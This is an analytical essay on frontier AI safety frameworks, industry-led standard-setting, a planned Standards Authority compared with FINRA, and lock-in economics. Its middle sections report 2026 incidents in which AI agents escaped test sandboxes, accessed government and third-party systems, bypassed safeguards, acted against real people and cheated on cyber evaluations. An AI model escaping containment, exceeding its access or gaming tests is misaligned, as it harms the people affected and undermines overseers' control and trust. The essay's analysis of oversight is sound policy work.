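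A high score doesn't guarantee safety, because a company earns credit for having thresholds and promising audits even if both are lax. A company may also break its promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results), although it had committed to sharing such results. Scores can also be too low, since some companies may do more than they write down.

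The spread between companies is as important for rule-writers as the low average. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each of the 65 criteria. Officials in 2025 could therefore have written a much stronger rule than the typical framework by choosing the best existing clause on each subject. That rule would have required more than any single company had promised, even though every clause was after-the-fact.

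### Which steps the frameworks include

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and related standards, including one for medical devices. Some of the researchers work at SaferAI, so their view isn't entirely separate from that organization's, but they looked for strengths as well as gaps.

The companies mostly work from a list of hazards, and nearly all of them cover some of the same four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The ISO standards describe how an organisation should search for whatever could go wrong, rather than listing hazards. None of the twelve companies that SaferAI rated scored above 10% on processes for finding new kinds of risk. Researchers have published many systematic lists of AI harms, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,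 Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically work out how people could misuse their systems.

The frameworks are weakest at defining how much risk a company would accept, where all twelve companies scored below 25%. Their thresholds describe abilities in words and rarely connect an ability to how likely or how severe the harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this also makes the tiers hard to compare. Outsiders, and perhaps the company itself, can't tell whether the top tier for cyberattacks is as dangerous as the top tier for biology.

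Companies rely heavily on model testing to analyse risk. They give fewer details about other methods, and they seldom explain how they estimate real-world harm from a test result or how they combine conflicting results. If a model answers 70% of expert virology questions correctly, the company learns something about the model's knowledge but not how many attacks will follow.

Few companies show that residual risk is low enough. Meta comes fairly close to the standard process, since it uses its risk levels to decide whether to stop development, withhold the model, or release it. Microsoft compares the risk before and after it applies safeguards. Neither practice is common. The companies also say little about how they would weigh residual risk against the benefits of release.

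Independent review is patchy. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had something like an executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes.

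The companies were ahead of the standards in several respects. Anthropic and Microsoft run a quick check for warning signs, then a deeper assessment if they find any, a method that Ziosi and colleagues rarely saw in general risk standards. Some companies give a model extra tools during a test to find out what customers could build with it. Some have channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 doesn't explicitly address, and OpenAI's framework provides for outsiders to stress-test its safeguards. ISO's standards on AI risk also predate general-purpose models, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. A legislature that had copied ISO 31000 instead of the company frameworks would have gained a more complete process but lost most of the tests specific to AI.

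### What existing practice missed in 2026

During tests in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) repeatedly acted on real systems in ways their operators had not intended. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

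The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, gave agents internet access during a cyberattack test to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector.

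Most safety frameworks concentrate on what a model might do after release, and treat testing as a way of finding out. In these events the harm came from the tests themselves, which exposed a gap that the ratings only hint at. Outside evaluators were poorly placed to notice the problem. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that they had mostly tested models before release through external interfaces, while much of the risk depends on how developers use models internally. Among the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its own staff's use of a model, and it finished that testing after a period of broad internal use.

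Researchers had anticipated parts of this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warned that advanced models could do harm before public release, through misuse by insiders, theft or the actions of autonomous systems. In March 2026, AISI published a set of tests for whether agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. In July it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The testers therefore had several warnings that agents could see beyond the limits of a test, but a benchmark and a few odd results fall far short of a working safety procedure.

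AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) concludes that progress in AI has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems", especially because risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. AISI depends on those companies' voluntary cooperation, so it has little reason to exaggerate their failings. It hopes to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than impose requirements. If it succeeds, the next standards will again draw on what developers do, this time after some of the gaps have become obvious.

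After its own incident, AISI tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests in real time, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments, which suggests that its earlier practices fell short in these areas. The same month, the American government published ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Under them, a developer should check that its monitors work, be able to shut down an agent, keep the evidence, notify the government, and verify that the containment holds before restarting.

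AISI sells nothing and had the same weakness, so it would be unfair to blame all this on companies cutting corners. The incidents show that the most expert people in the field, in companies and in government, were relying on tests that could themselves cause harm. They don't show how common such failures are, since the public knows only about those that somebody noticed and reported.

### Is it fair to compare AI with aviation?

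Defenders of the companies can reply that there was nothing earlier to compare the frameworks with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea of such frameworks to 2023, the year the British government titled its guidance *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. A year later the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, acknowledged in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the measurement of AI safety was immature and that researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on. Airlines took decades, and many crashes, to reach their present standard. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this, and describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark.

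Raters also bring their own views about which risks matter. One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company might reject that call for respectable reasons. Cohere leaves self-replicating AI out of its framework, arguing that studies of the danger lack mature methods. A rater who agreed with Cohere would presumably score it higher. Stelling and colleagues also mark down phrases such as "we may consider", though a company could argue that firm promises are unwise while the science is changing so fast.

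This reply is a good reason not to read 34% as an ordinary failing grade. It applies less well to the 51% figure, which is based on a comparison with promises that other AI companies had already made. If Microsoft's framework lacks a provision that Anthropic's contains, the youth of the field doesn't explain the difference. Size or business model might, though Microsoft has plenty of staff.

### Missing science and choice

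The frameworks' weaknesses matter for codification only where companies could have done better at the time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly distinguishes between problems on which scientists lack agreement, conflicts with established risk management, and cases where everyone knows what to do but organisations fail to do it.

The SaferAI scores give a rough way to tell these apart. Combining the best governance provisions from all the companies would give a score of 75%, while the median is 20%. For risk analysis, the figures are 28% and 17%. Most companies hadn't adopted the good governance provisions that existed, but in risk analysis even the best companies had little to copy. The 28% doesn't prove that the science was missing, because the companies might all have avoided stating numbers so that nobody could hold them to the result.

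Estimating the probability of a catastrophe is the clearest case of missing science. Nobody has a reliable way to turn test scores into a yearly chance of disaster, and in the weapons example above, both the number of people who will try and the help they would get are guesses. The science is also missing for safeguards against loss of control, where the frameworks mostly describe research directions instead of working measures. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. But OpenAI doubts that such arguments can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft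 or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

Most of the governance gaps come from companies' choices. A company needs no scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer, set up an internal audit team, say who can stop a release, or publish its reasons for changing its framework. It can also decide not to relax its safeguards whenever a rival does, though a comparison clause may protect it from losing customers. Trials that measure how much a model helps real people with a dangerous task are expensive, but they need no breakthrough either, because they are ordinary controlled experiments. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the flagship models it assessed.

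How well testers contained agents also depended largely on their choices, or at least on their attention. AISI reported its incident in August 2026, and by 1 October it had made its three changes and could resume most of its testing, though it had more work to do. The American agencies built their ten practices on existing cybersecurity guidance. Restricting internet access and watching a test as it runs were feasible well before the summer of 2026, although new problems remain, such as agents that can find flaws in the software that contains them.

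Setting a tolerable level of risk is partly a scientific problem and partly a choice. A company can't yet prove that its model will cause less than one catastrophe in ten thousand years, but it can state that as the most it would accept and explain how far its evidence falls short. The parliamentary committee argues that decisions about acceptable risk belong to the government, which is accountable to Parliament. A legislature could have set such a limit in 2025. It would have had no good way to check compliance, but companies would have had to defend their tests and safeguards against a published limit.

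## Who writes AI safety standards?

Several kinds of groups write AI safety standards or the guidance that precedes them, and the leading developers take part in most of these groups. In 2025 a rule-writer could have assembled a strong standard from the best clauses in twelve companies' frameworks, but whether anyone does so depends on who drafts the text. In September 2026, news outlets reported that three of the leading developers were planning their own standards body.

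### The existing venues

| Venue | Who takes part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI | Experts in national delegations | National members, with one vote each |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee on AI | Experts sent mainly by national standards bodies | National standards bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | 13 independent experts, with comments from more than 1,000 contributors | The experts wrote the text; the European Commission published it |
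| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government staff, who test models with developers' cooperation | The Commerce Department |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government staff, who also rely on developers' cooperation | The British government |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | The member companies |

Each country has an equal vote in the international committee, so a large company can't outvote a small state. But the company's employees can sit in several delegations, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that industry usually leads this kind of work. ISO and the IEC also act on members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda. These proposals have to show a market need, so a safety test that mainly benefits outsiders may never be proposed.

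ISO lists the committee's members by country, so the list doesn't show how many delegates work for AI developers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the European committee's members by employer and reported in January 2025 that more than half of the roughly 140 members worked for companies or consultancies. The count is only a rough guide to power, since the national bodies hold the votes and consultants have many kinds of client. The European committee also works mostly on high-risk uses such as hiring software, not on frontier models.

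The European standards are also late. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* points out that the standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline, and argues that companies are writing the standards by default. A company that certifies its own system against a vague legal requirement has to decide what the requirement means. Its paperwork may then become the working definition, because a court has nothing else to consult. The article proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. California's SB 53 largely fails this test on technical matters.

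Government institutes could in principle give the public a technically informed voice in standard-setting. The 2024 study recommends them for this reason, though it found that they had done little of this work so far. Their position is also uneven. In Britain, AISI's new vice-chair will also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In the United States, CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

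A company can join many standards groups at once. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine in which the company takes part, including the ISO/IEC committee and a consortium led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI helped found three of the nine, including the Frontier Model Forum, which it set up with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and the Appia Foundation. The Appia Foundation will turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that outside assessors can check.

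### Three companies plan a standards authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a body led by the United States and paid for by the AI companies. It would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous.

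OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Most public information about the plan comes from this report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan.

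Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now plan to regulate themselves, first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a body run jointly by government and industry. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary of the original report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

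According to 李, the Authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model is deployed
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- certifying auditors and audit organisations

The work on voluntary commitments would clearly produce an after-the-fact standard. The other tasks could go beyond current practice, depending on what the Authority asks for. Its planners hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some planners doubted it had the resources to keep up.

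The planners had discussed several well-known people for the leadership, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The planners had not yet approached some of these candidates. Christiano's two posts illustrate how few people have the relevant expertise, and how hard it would be to staff such a body with experts who have no ties to a developer.

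There was no public sign of a launch by 5 December 2026. Meanwhile, in October, a White House task force had assigned a senior defence official to design a process for developers to report incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It is unclear whether the Authority would contribute to that process or duplicate it.

Better incident reporting rules would be useful. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the example of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

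The signatories of the White House accord will probably have to choose their external auditors before the Authority exists to say who is qualified. If the Authority opens in 2027, a handful of audit firms may already be at work, using methods their clients have accepted, and it will be tempted to certify what they do.

### OpenAI's case for shared standards

OpenAI set out its reasons in two documents that September. In the first, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, the company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), argues that frontier developers "largely set their own rules", and that democratically accountable standards and independent checks should replace this private system. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. Until then, it will help develop, "with or without government support", industry standards that would complement the law.

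Lehane would start with monitoring. He says developers should watch for models that pursue goals against their operators' intentions, and should show that their safeguards work. OpenAI is already writing its own framework for reporting such incidents and hopes it will inform federal rules. Lehane also describes a route to national law in which states converge on common safeguards and Congress later adopts them. He adds that harmonising the rules should not freeze them. But if Congress follows this route, OpenAI's internal categories could become an industry standard and then law, and people could easily lose track of who chose them.

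The second document, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, appeared on 21 September and proposes that the United States lead an international effort. It pays particular attention to recursive self-improvement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, summarises three areas for standards. Developers would measure how much autonomous research happens inside their companies, agree on which automated research processes call for immediate human review, and classify and report incidents on a common severity scale.

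The state laws largely omit these subjects, and few companies have settled practices in them. Standards could therefore be written, at least in part, before companies establish their practices. The proposal would run the work through CAISI and national industry bodies, and consult independent experts, academics and developers of both open and closed models. The standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and each government would decide whether to put them into law. That role is modest given OpenAI's warning that the technology could leave humans unable to oversee research they no longer understand, although the company wants binding national rules alongside the standards.

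By 30 November the company's language was stronger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company offers as a starting point for shared safety standards, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A shared limit of that kind would constrain OpenAI's own main product, which doesn't fit very well with the simple story that incumbents write standards to avoid restraint. Only an actual limit, with some means of enforcing it, would show how much restraint the company would accept.

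### What FINRA has that the AI plan lacks

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Congress authorised such bodies in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and members' fees fund most of FINRA's work.

To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. The SEC normally publishes the proposal, invites comments, and approves it only if it is consistent with securities law. Some routine changes take effect at once, though the SEC can suspend them. FINRA sets the exams that brokers must pass, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break its rules. A firm that objects to a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The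 SEC also inspects FINRA and can amend its rules.

Even industry self-regulation under government oversight can fail. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for not properly policing Nasdaq dealers who had coordinated their price quotes. The association had been too close to the firms it regulated. But the SEC had the power to investigate the association and demand reforms, and it did both.

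The AI plan takes from FINRA the idea of an industry body that writes rules and certifies people. As reported in September, it leaves out nearly everything that the government adds:

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law for nearly all firms that deal with the public | No law requires it; terms undecided |
| New rules | The SEC reviews them, usually after public comment | No outside approval |
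| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | No public body named |
| Supervision | The SEC | None |

Voluntary membership may be the most serious of these gaps. A brokerage firm that leaves FINRA loses most of its business, but an AI developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models. The Authority would have to keep its standards acceptable to the member most likely to leave, unless customers, insurers or governments required membership.

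The industry's size also matters, because three firms founded this organisation and could dictate terms to it more easily than to one with thousands of members. Competitors who privately agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, and government supervision would reduce that risk. The companies therefore have a selfish reason to want a supervisor, at least for the coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's original proposal.

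### How authors shape a standard

People who write safety standards need information that only incumbents have. Officials who want to define a serious incident during training need to know what ordinary misbehaviour looks like, and the companies hold those records. A company's engineers can bias a standard without meaning to, because they know best the dangers that their own monitoring catches. Before the summer of 2026, a committee of only experienced model testers might well have written a careful standard on test results and paid too little attention to the harm that the tests could do. According to Just Security, few people are trained in both the engineering and the law, so regulators also struggle to challenge what a company tells them.

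Taking part also takes a lot of staff time. Suppose each of OpenAI's nine standards groups takes up a quarter of one specialist's time. That adds up to a little over two full-time jobs, which is trivial for OpenAI but almost half the staff of a nonprofit with five employees. The nonprofit will pick one or two groups and miss the rest. Since committees settle many details in long technical meetings, people who can attend all of them have an advantage even if everyone has a formal right to comment.

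Those who write a standard can also choose requirements they already meet. A company that has a monitoring system will naturally propose monitoring and describe it in a way that fits its own system. The resulting standard tends to match the leading companies' current practice. It may still raise the average, because many developers do much less.

A company can also gain from a strict standard. Suppose a new audit requirement costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. If two small rivals leave the market and their customers bring the large company another $50 million in profit, the large company comes out $30 million ahead. It would then support the audit even if the audit did nothing for safety. The audit might also prevent a disaster, in which case the public would benefit from a rule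 the company supported for selfish reasons. An author's motive is therefore a reason to examine a requirement closely, but the requirement has to be judged by its effects.

### Who counts as frontier, and what happens to open models

The Authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models it evaluates. According to 李, the planners expected the first round to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

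At first this would spare them the cost. But developers outside the group when it writes the rules may have to follow them in a year or two. That depends largely on whether the threshold is fixed or moves with the best models. If it is fixed, open models will reach it as they improve, and Lehane expects them to get closer and closer to today's frontier. If it moves, open models may never reach it, even when they can do everything that made the first frontier models dangerous.

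Some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry, and that open-model developers in particular will find it hard to take part. This worry has a technical basis, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor customers, block accounts, or withdraw the model, while a developer that has released its weights can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. A standard that requires continuous monitoring of use would therefore be easy for OpenAI to meet and impossible for an open release, even if nobody who wrote the standard wanted to exclude anyone.

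The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accusing the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, and says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies and came last in SaferAI's ratings, so he has an interest of his own, but he could still be right. He is asking for a seat for companies like his, which the planners could grant without weakening any safety requirement.

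OpenAI responds that standards should not favour particular companies or business models, and that frontier rules should not become what Lehane calls "open-weights policy by another name". It would limit mandatory requirements to a handful of well-funded laboratories. Defenders of a strict standard can add that nobody can recall an open model after release, so if it could help someone build a biological weapon, a rule that is harder on open developers may simply reflect the danger. A fair test of each clause is whether a developer could achieve its purpose in another way, such as by removing dangerous knowledge before release. A standard can allow such alternatives by specifying the level of protection required instead of prescribing the incumbents' own method.

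### Influence is easier to show than capture

The best argument for letting the developers go first is that nobody else is ready. Congress hasn't passed a law, the federal plan stalled, and CAISI is short of resources. Hassabis argues that large-scale testing needs expensive computers and highly paid specialists, and that industry will have to provide most of the money. OpenAI has compared shared safety standards for frontier laboratories to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. The 2024 study on government institutes partly supports this argument. It rates a small group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive committee poorly on both speed and expertise. Three companies writing standards on their own would presumably be even faster but have even less legitimacy.

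Critics can reply that an interim body run by industry may make a public one seem less urgent. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution without solving the problem. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

There is plenty of evidence that incumbents have influenced AI standards. OpenAI belongs to nine standards groups, the EU Code uses the headings of company frameworks, and OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law treats existing voluntary commitments and state laws as building blocks. It is harder to tell whether incumbents have captured the standards, because we would see much the same evidence if officials had consulted the companies sensibly and served the public well.

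Proving capture would require tracing a particular change in the text to a company's request and showing that the change left the public worse off than a feasible alternative. The weakening of California's SB 53 under industry pressure comes fairly close. There is much less evidence of capture in the standards committees. Just Security is right that industry participants have an incentive to keep specifications loose, but the article doesn't trace a weak clause to a company's intervention. The planned Authority hasn't published any clauses to examine.

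Researchers could test the charge if standards bodies released each draft, the comments on it and the reasons for accepting or rejecting those comments. FINRA's proposals go through much of this process in public because the SEC requires it. The extent of corporate influence on workplace exposure limits came to light only decades after committees had set many of them.

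## How can a standard keep a weak practice in place?

The influence of incumbents can explain how a weak clause gets into a standard, but not why it stays there after people know better. Economists have argued since the 1980s about a similar question, why a whole industry might keep using something inferior when nobody forces it to. Most of their examples involve products that have to work together. Compatibility matters much less for safety testing, so only some of the theory applies. The law and the habits of people who have learned a particular standard are other reasons it might not change.

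### How the typewriter keyboard became fixed

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to a typewriter that Christopher Sholes was developing in the late 1860s. The metal bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck their keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jamming. Rival makers soon found ways to avoid the problem, and some sold keyboards with more sensible layouts. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, so the industry could still have switched layouts easily, but by the mid-1890s it was settling on QWERTY.

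David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on QWERTY machines. Three conditions then kept the layout in use. A typist's training had to match the employer's machine. Each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, which gave the next student a reason to learn QWERTY. And typists could not easily retrain, while manufacturers could change their keyboards at little cost, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

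*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) turned this kind of story into a general model. Puffert's survey of the debate, *Path Dependence*, reproduces one of Arthur's numerical examples. The first user gets a benefit of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. A's benefit rises by 1 for every ten previous adopters, and B's rises by 3. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to later users. Someone who arrives after ninety others have chosen A gets 19 from it, but would have got 31 from B if the ninety had chosen B instead. Each user made the best choice available on arrival. Arthur also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily undo such an outcome.

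A better standard may also arrive after everyone has settled on an old one. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows that the first users to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. Each user therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and a worthwhile change may never start. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". Their model can also produce "excess momentum", in which an industry switches too readily and strands the people who invested in the old standard.

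These effects are weaker for AI safety tests, but auditors and regulators can recreate them. Suppose officials expect a list of dangerous capabilities, and one company instead sends an estimate of the yearly probability of disaster. That company has to teach the officials how to interpret the estimate, and its competitors can later use the same method without doing that work.

### The case against lock-in

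Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, economists and persistent critics of this literature, think that markets usually escape such traps. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that the owner of technology B could sell it below cost to early users and recover the money later. Users who expect a hundred others to join them might also choose B from the start. An industry can get stuck with A only if somebody knows that B is better but can't profit from that knowledge.

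Their main example is home video. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling the rival VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Buyers chose VHS for its longer recording time, despite Sony's early lead.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the keyboard story. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's keyboard, patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Their later survey, *Path Dependence* (1998), reports that Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, supervised the Navy study, which they consider rigged. In the studies they prefer, the advantage of Dvorak's keyboard is 2% to 6% at most. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), an article on the blog Jane Takes On History, cites laboratory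 experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who in 2009 found no case of participants staying with an inferior product.

The critics have not answered everything. Puffert notes that they never dealt with David's account of how third-party typing schools helped QWERTY win in the first place. He adds that defenders of the theory mostly had in mind cases where nobody could have foreseen which option would turn out better. But Liebowitz and Margolis did sort out what people mean when they say that history has trapped an industry. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the general term for outcomes that depend on earlier choices:

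- First degree: an early choice persists, but it was as good as any other.
- Second degree: an early choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this when making it.
- Third degree: people had a feasible way to recognise and reach a better outcome, either at the start or later, and did not take it.

Only third-degree path dependence involves a mistake that people could have avoided or could still correct. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the milder forms are common but complain that writers often use them to make the third-degree form sound plausible.

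### When is it still worth switching?

Suppose a stricter safety practice would cost an industry $2 million more than a weaker one if companies adopted it from the start. Instead, a standard records the weaker practice, and companies hire staff, buy tools and sign contracts to suit it. Switching would then cost $6 million. Whether they should switch depends on how much harm the stricter practice would prevent.

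| Harm prevented | Net gain from adopting it at the outset | Net gain from switching now |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3 million | −$1 million |
| $8 million | $6 million | $2 million |

In the $5 million case, the stricter practice was the right choice at the start but is no longer worth adopting. This is second-degree path dependence if nobody could have known at the start how much harm the practice would prevent. If the rule-writers did know and chose the weaker practice anyway, Liebowitz and Margolis would call it third-degree, because a feasible improvement existed at the time. Blaming the rule-writers therefore requires evidence of what they knew when they wrote the standard. The legal scholar Mark Roe's label for a path that is "not the best but not worth fixing" avoids this question.

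The obstacle in the $5 million case should also shrink with time, because the extra $4 million comes from things that companies built around the weaker practice, and those eventually wear out. A newcomer, or a company replacing its whole testing system, would again pay only about $2 million extra for the stricter practice. This is a reasonable argument for grandfathering, since a rule-writer could require the stricter practice of these companies and exempt everyone else for the time being.

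Some old choices outlast all the original equipment. The British engineer George Stephenson took the standard railway gauge from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes still use it. Puffert explains that railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit an old one. A safety standard can last in the same way if companies, auditors and regulators replace their parts of the system at different times.

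The $8 million case is third-degree path dependence. Switching would bring a net gain of $2 million even after everyone has invested in the weaker practice, so the cost of the change can't be the whole explanation if nobody switches. Several other things could stop it:

- Much of the harm may fall on outsiders, so that the company gains too little from preventing it.
- The first company to switch may pay more than those that follow.
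- A company may lose legal protection if it departs from the standard.
- The procedure for revising the standard may put the burden of proof on whoever wants to tighten it.
- Grandfathering may exempt the companies that most need to change, even after their old systems have worn out.
- A comparison clause may let each company wait for its rivals.

An early standard and harm to outsiders can together produce lock-in. Suppose the company would suffer $3 million of the $8 million in harm. At the outset, it would have paid $2 million to avoid that loss without any law requiring it to. Now it would have to pay $6 million to avoid the same loss, so it refuses. If the standard led the company to build around the weaker practice, the standard is part of the reason it refuses. If the company's own share were only $1 million, it would have refused at the outset too, so the standard would not be a reason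 for the refusal.

The same split weakens the remedy Liebowitz and Margolis have in mind. A firm that invents a better safety test can charge developers at most what the test is worth to them, and the outsiders who would gain the other $5 million have no practical way to pay. In their 1998 survey, Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that markets offer rewards for finding a better solution, which politics and law often do not, and that they are "less sanguine" about escaping lock-in where law evolves from earlier law.

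The third degree has a further difficulty, because Liebowitz and Margolis count the expense of arranging a change among its costs. If revising the standard took $3 million worth of meetings, consultation and litigation, the $2 million gain would disappear, and they would conclude that the industry should keep its current practice. According to Puffert, David considers the third degree incoherent. He has a point, since counting every obstacle as a cost can make almost any bad practice look efficient. But much of the expense of revising a written standard depends on procedures its drafters chose, and they could have made revision cheaper before anyone had invested in the weaker practice.

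### Staff, tools and auditors

The increase from $2 million to $6 million in the example could come from people's training rather than equipment. By the 1890s, retraining typists had become the expensive part of switching to a different typewriter system, and something similar can happen with safety standards. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) likens an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lasting capital equipment. People have put effort into learning them, and that learning is useful only as long as everyone keeps using them.

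A safety standard leads companies to write report templates and trainers to build courses around them. Auditors draw up checklists, software firms sell programs that collect the required evidence, and regulators design forms with matching headings. A company that wants to report something different may find that its auditor's checklist has no place for it. The auditor could add one, but would then have to train staff to judge the answer and explain it to the regulator.

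Under the White House accord, outside auditors will check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. Audit firms will recruit and train people to do this, and those people may do it well without being able to judge whether the controls are adequate for the danger. If a later rule required that judgment, firms would need people who know how AI systems fail. A firm that had spent two years building a team of compliance checkers would have some reason to oppose such a rule.

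Past test results also give a company a reason to keep using the same tests. A developer that has run the same evaluation on five generations of models can show a trend. If it switches to a better evaluation, it can't extend that trend unless it runs both for a while or retests the earlier models.

AI developers have one advantage over railways. Their models keep becoming too capable for existing tests, so developers often have to build new ones, and each time they can adopt a stricter method at close to the original cost. But the categories people have learned to think in will probably last longer than any particular test. A team that has always treated public release as the moment of danger may keep scheduling its best tests for that moment, even after replacing all its original tests.

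### Legal protection for following the text

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, general-purpose models and high-risk systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to conform with the Act's obligations. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover" the obligations, so it doesn't extend to subjects a standard omits.

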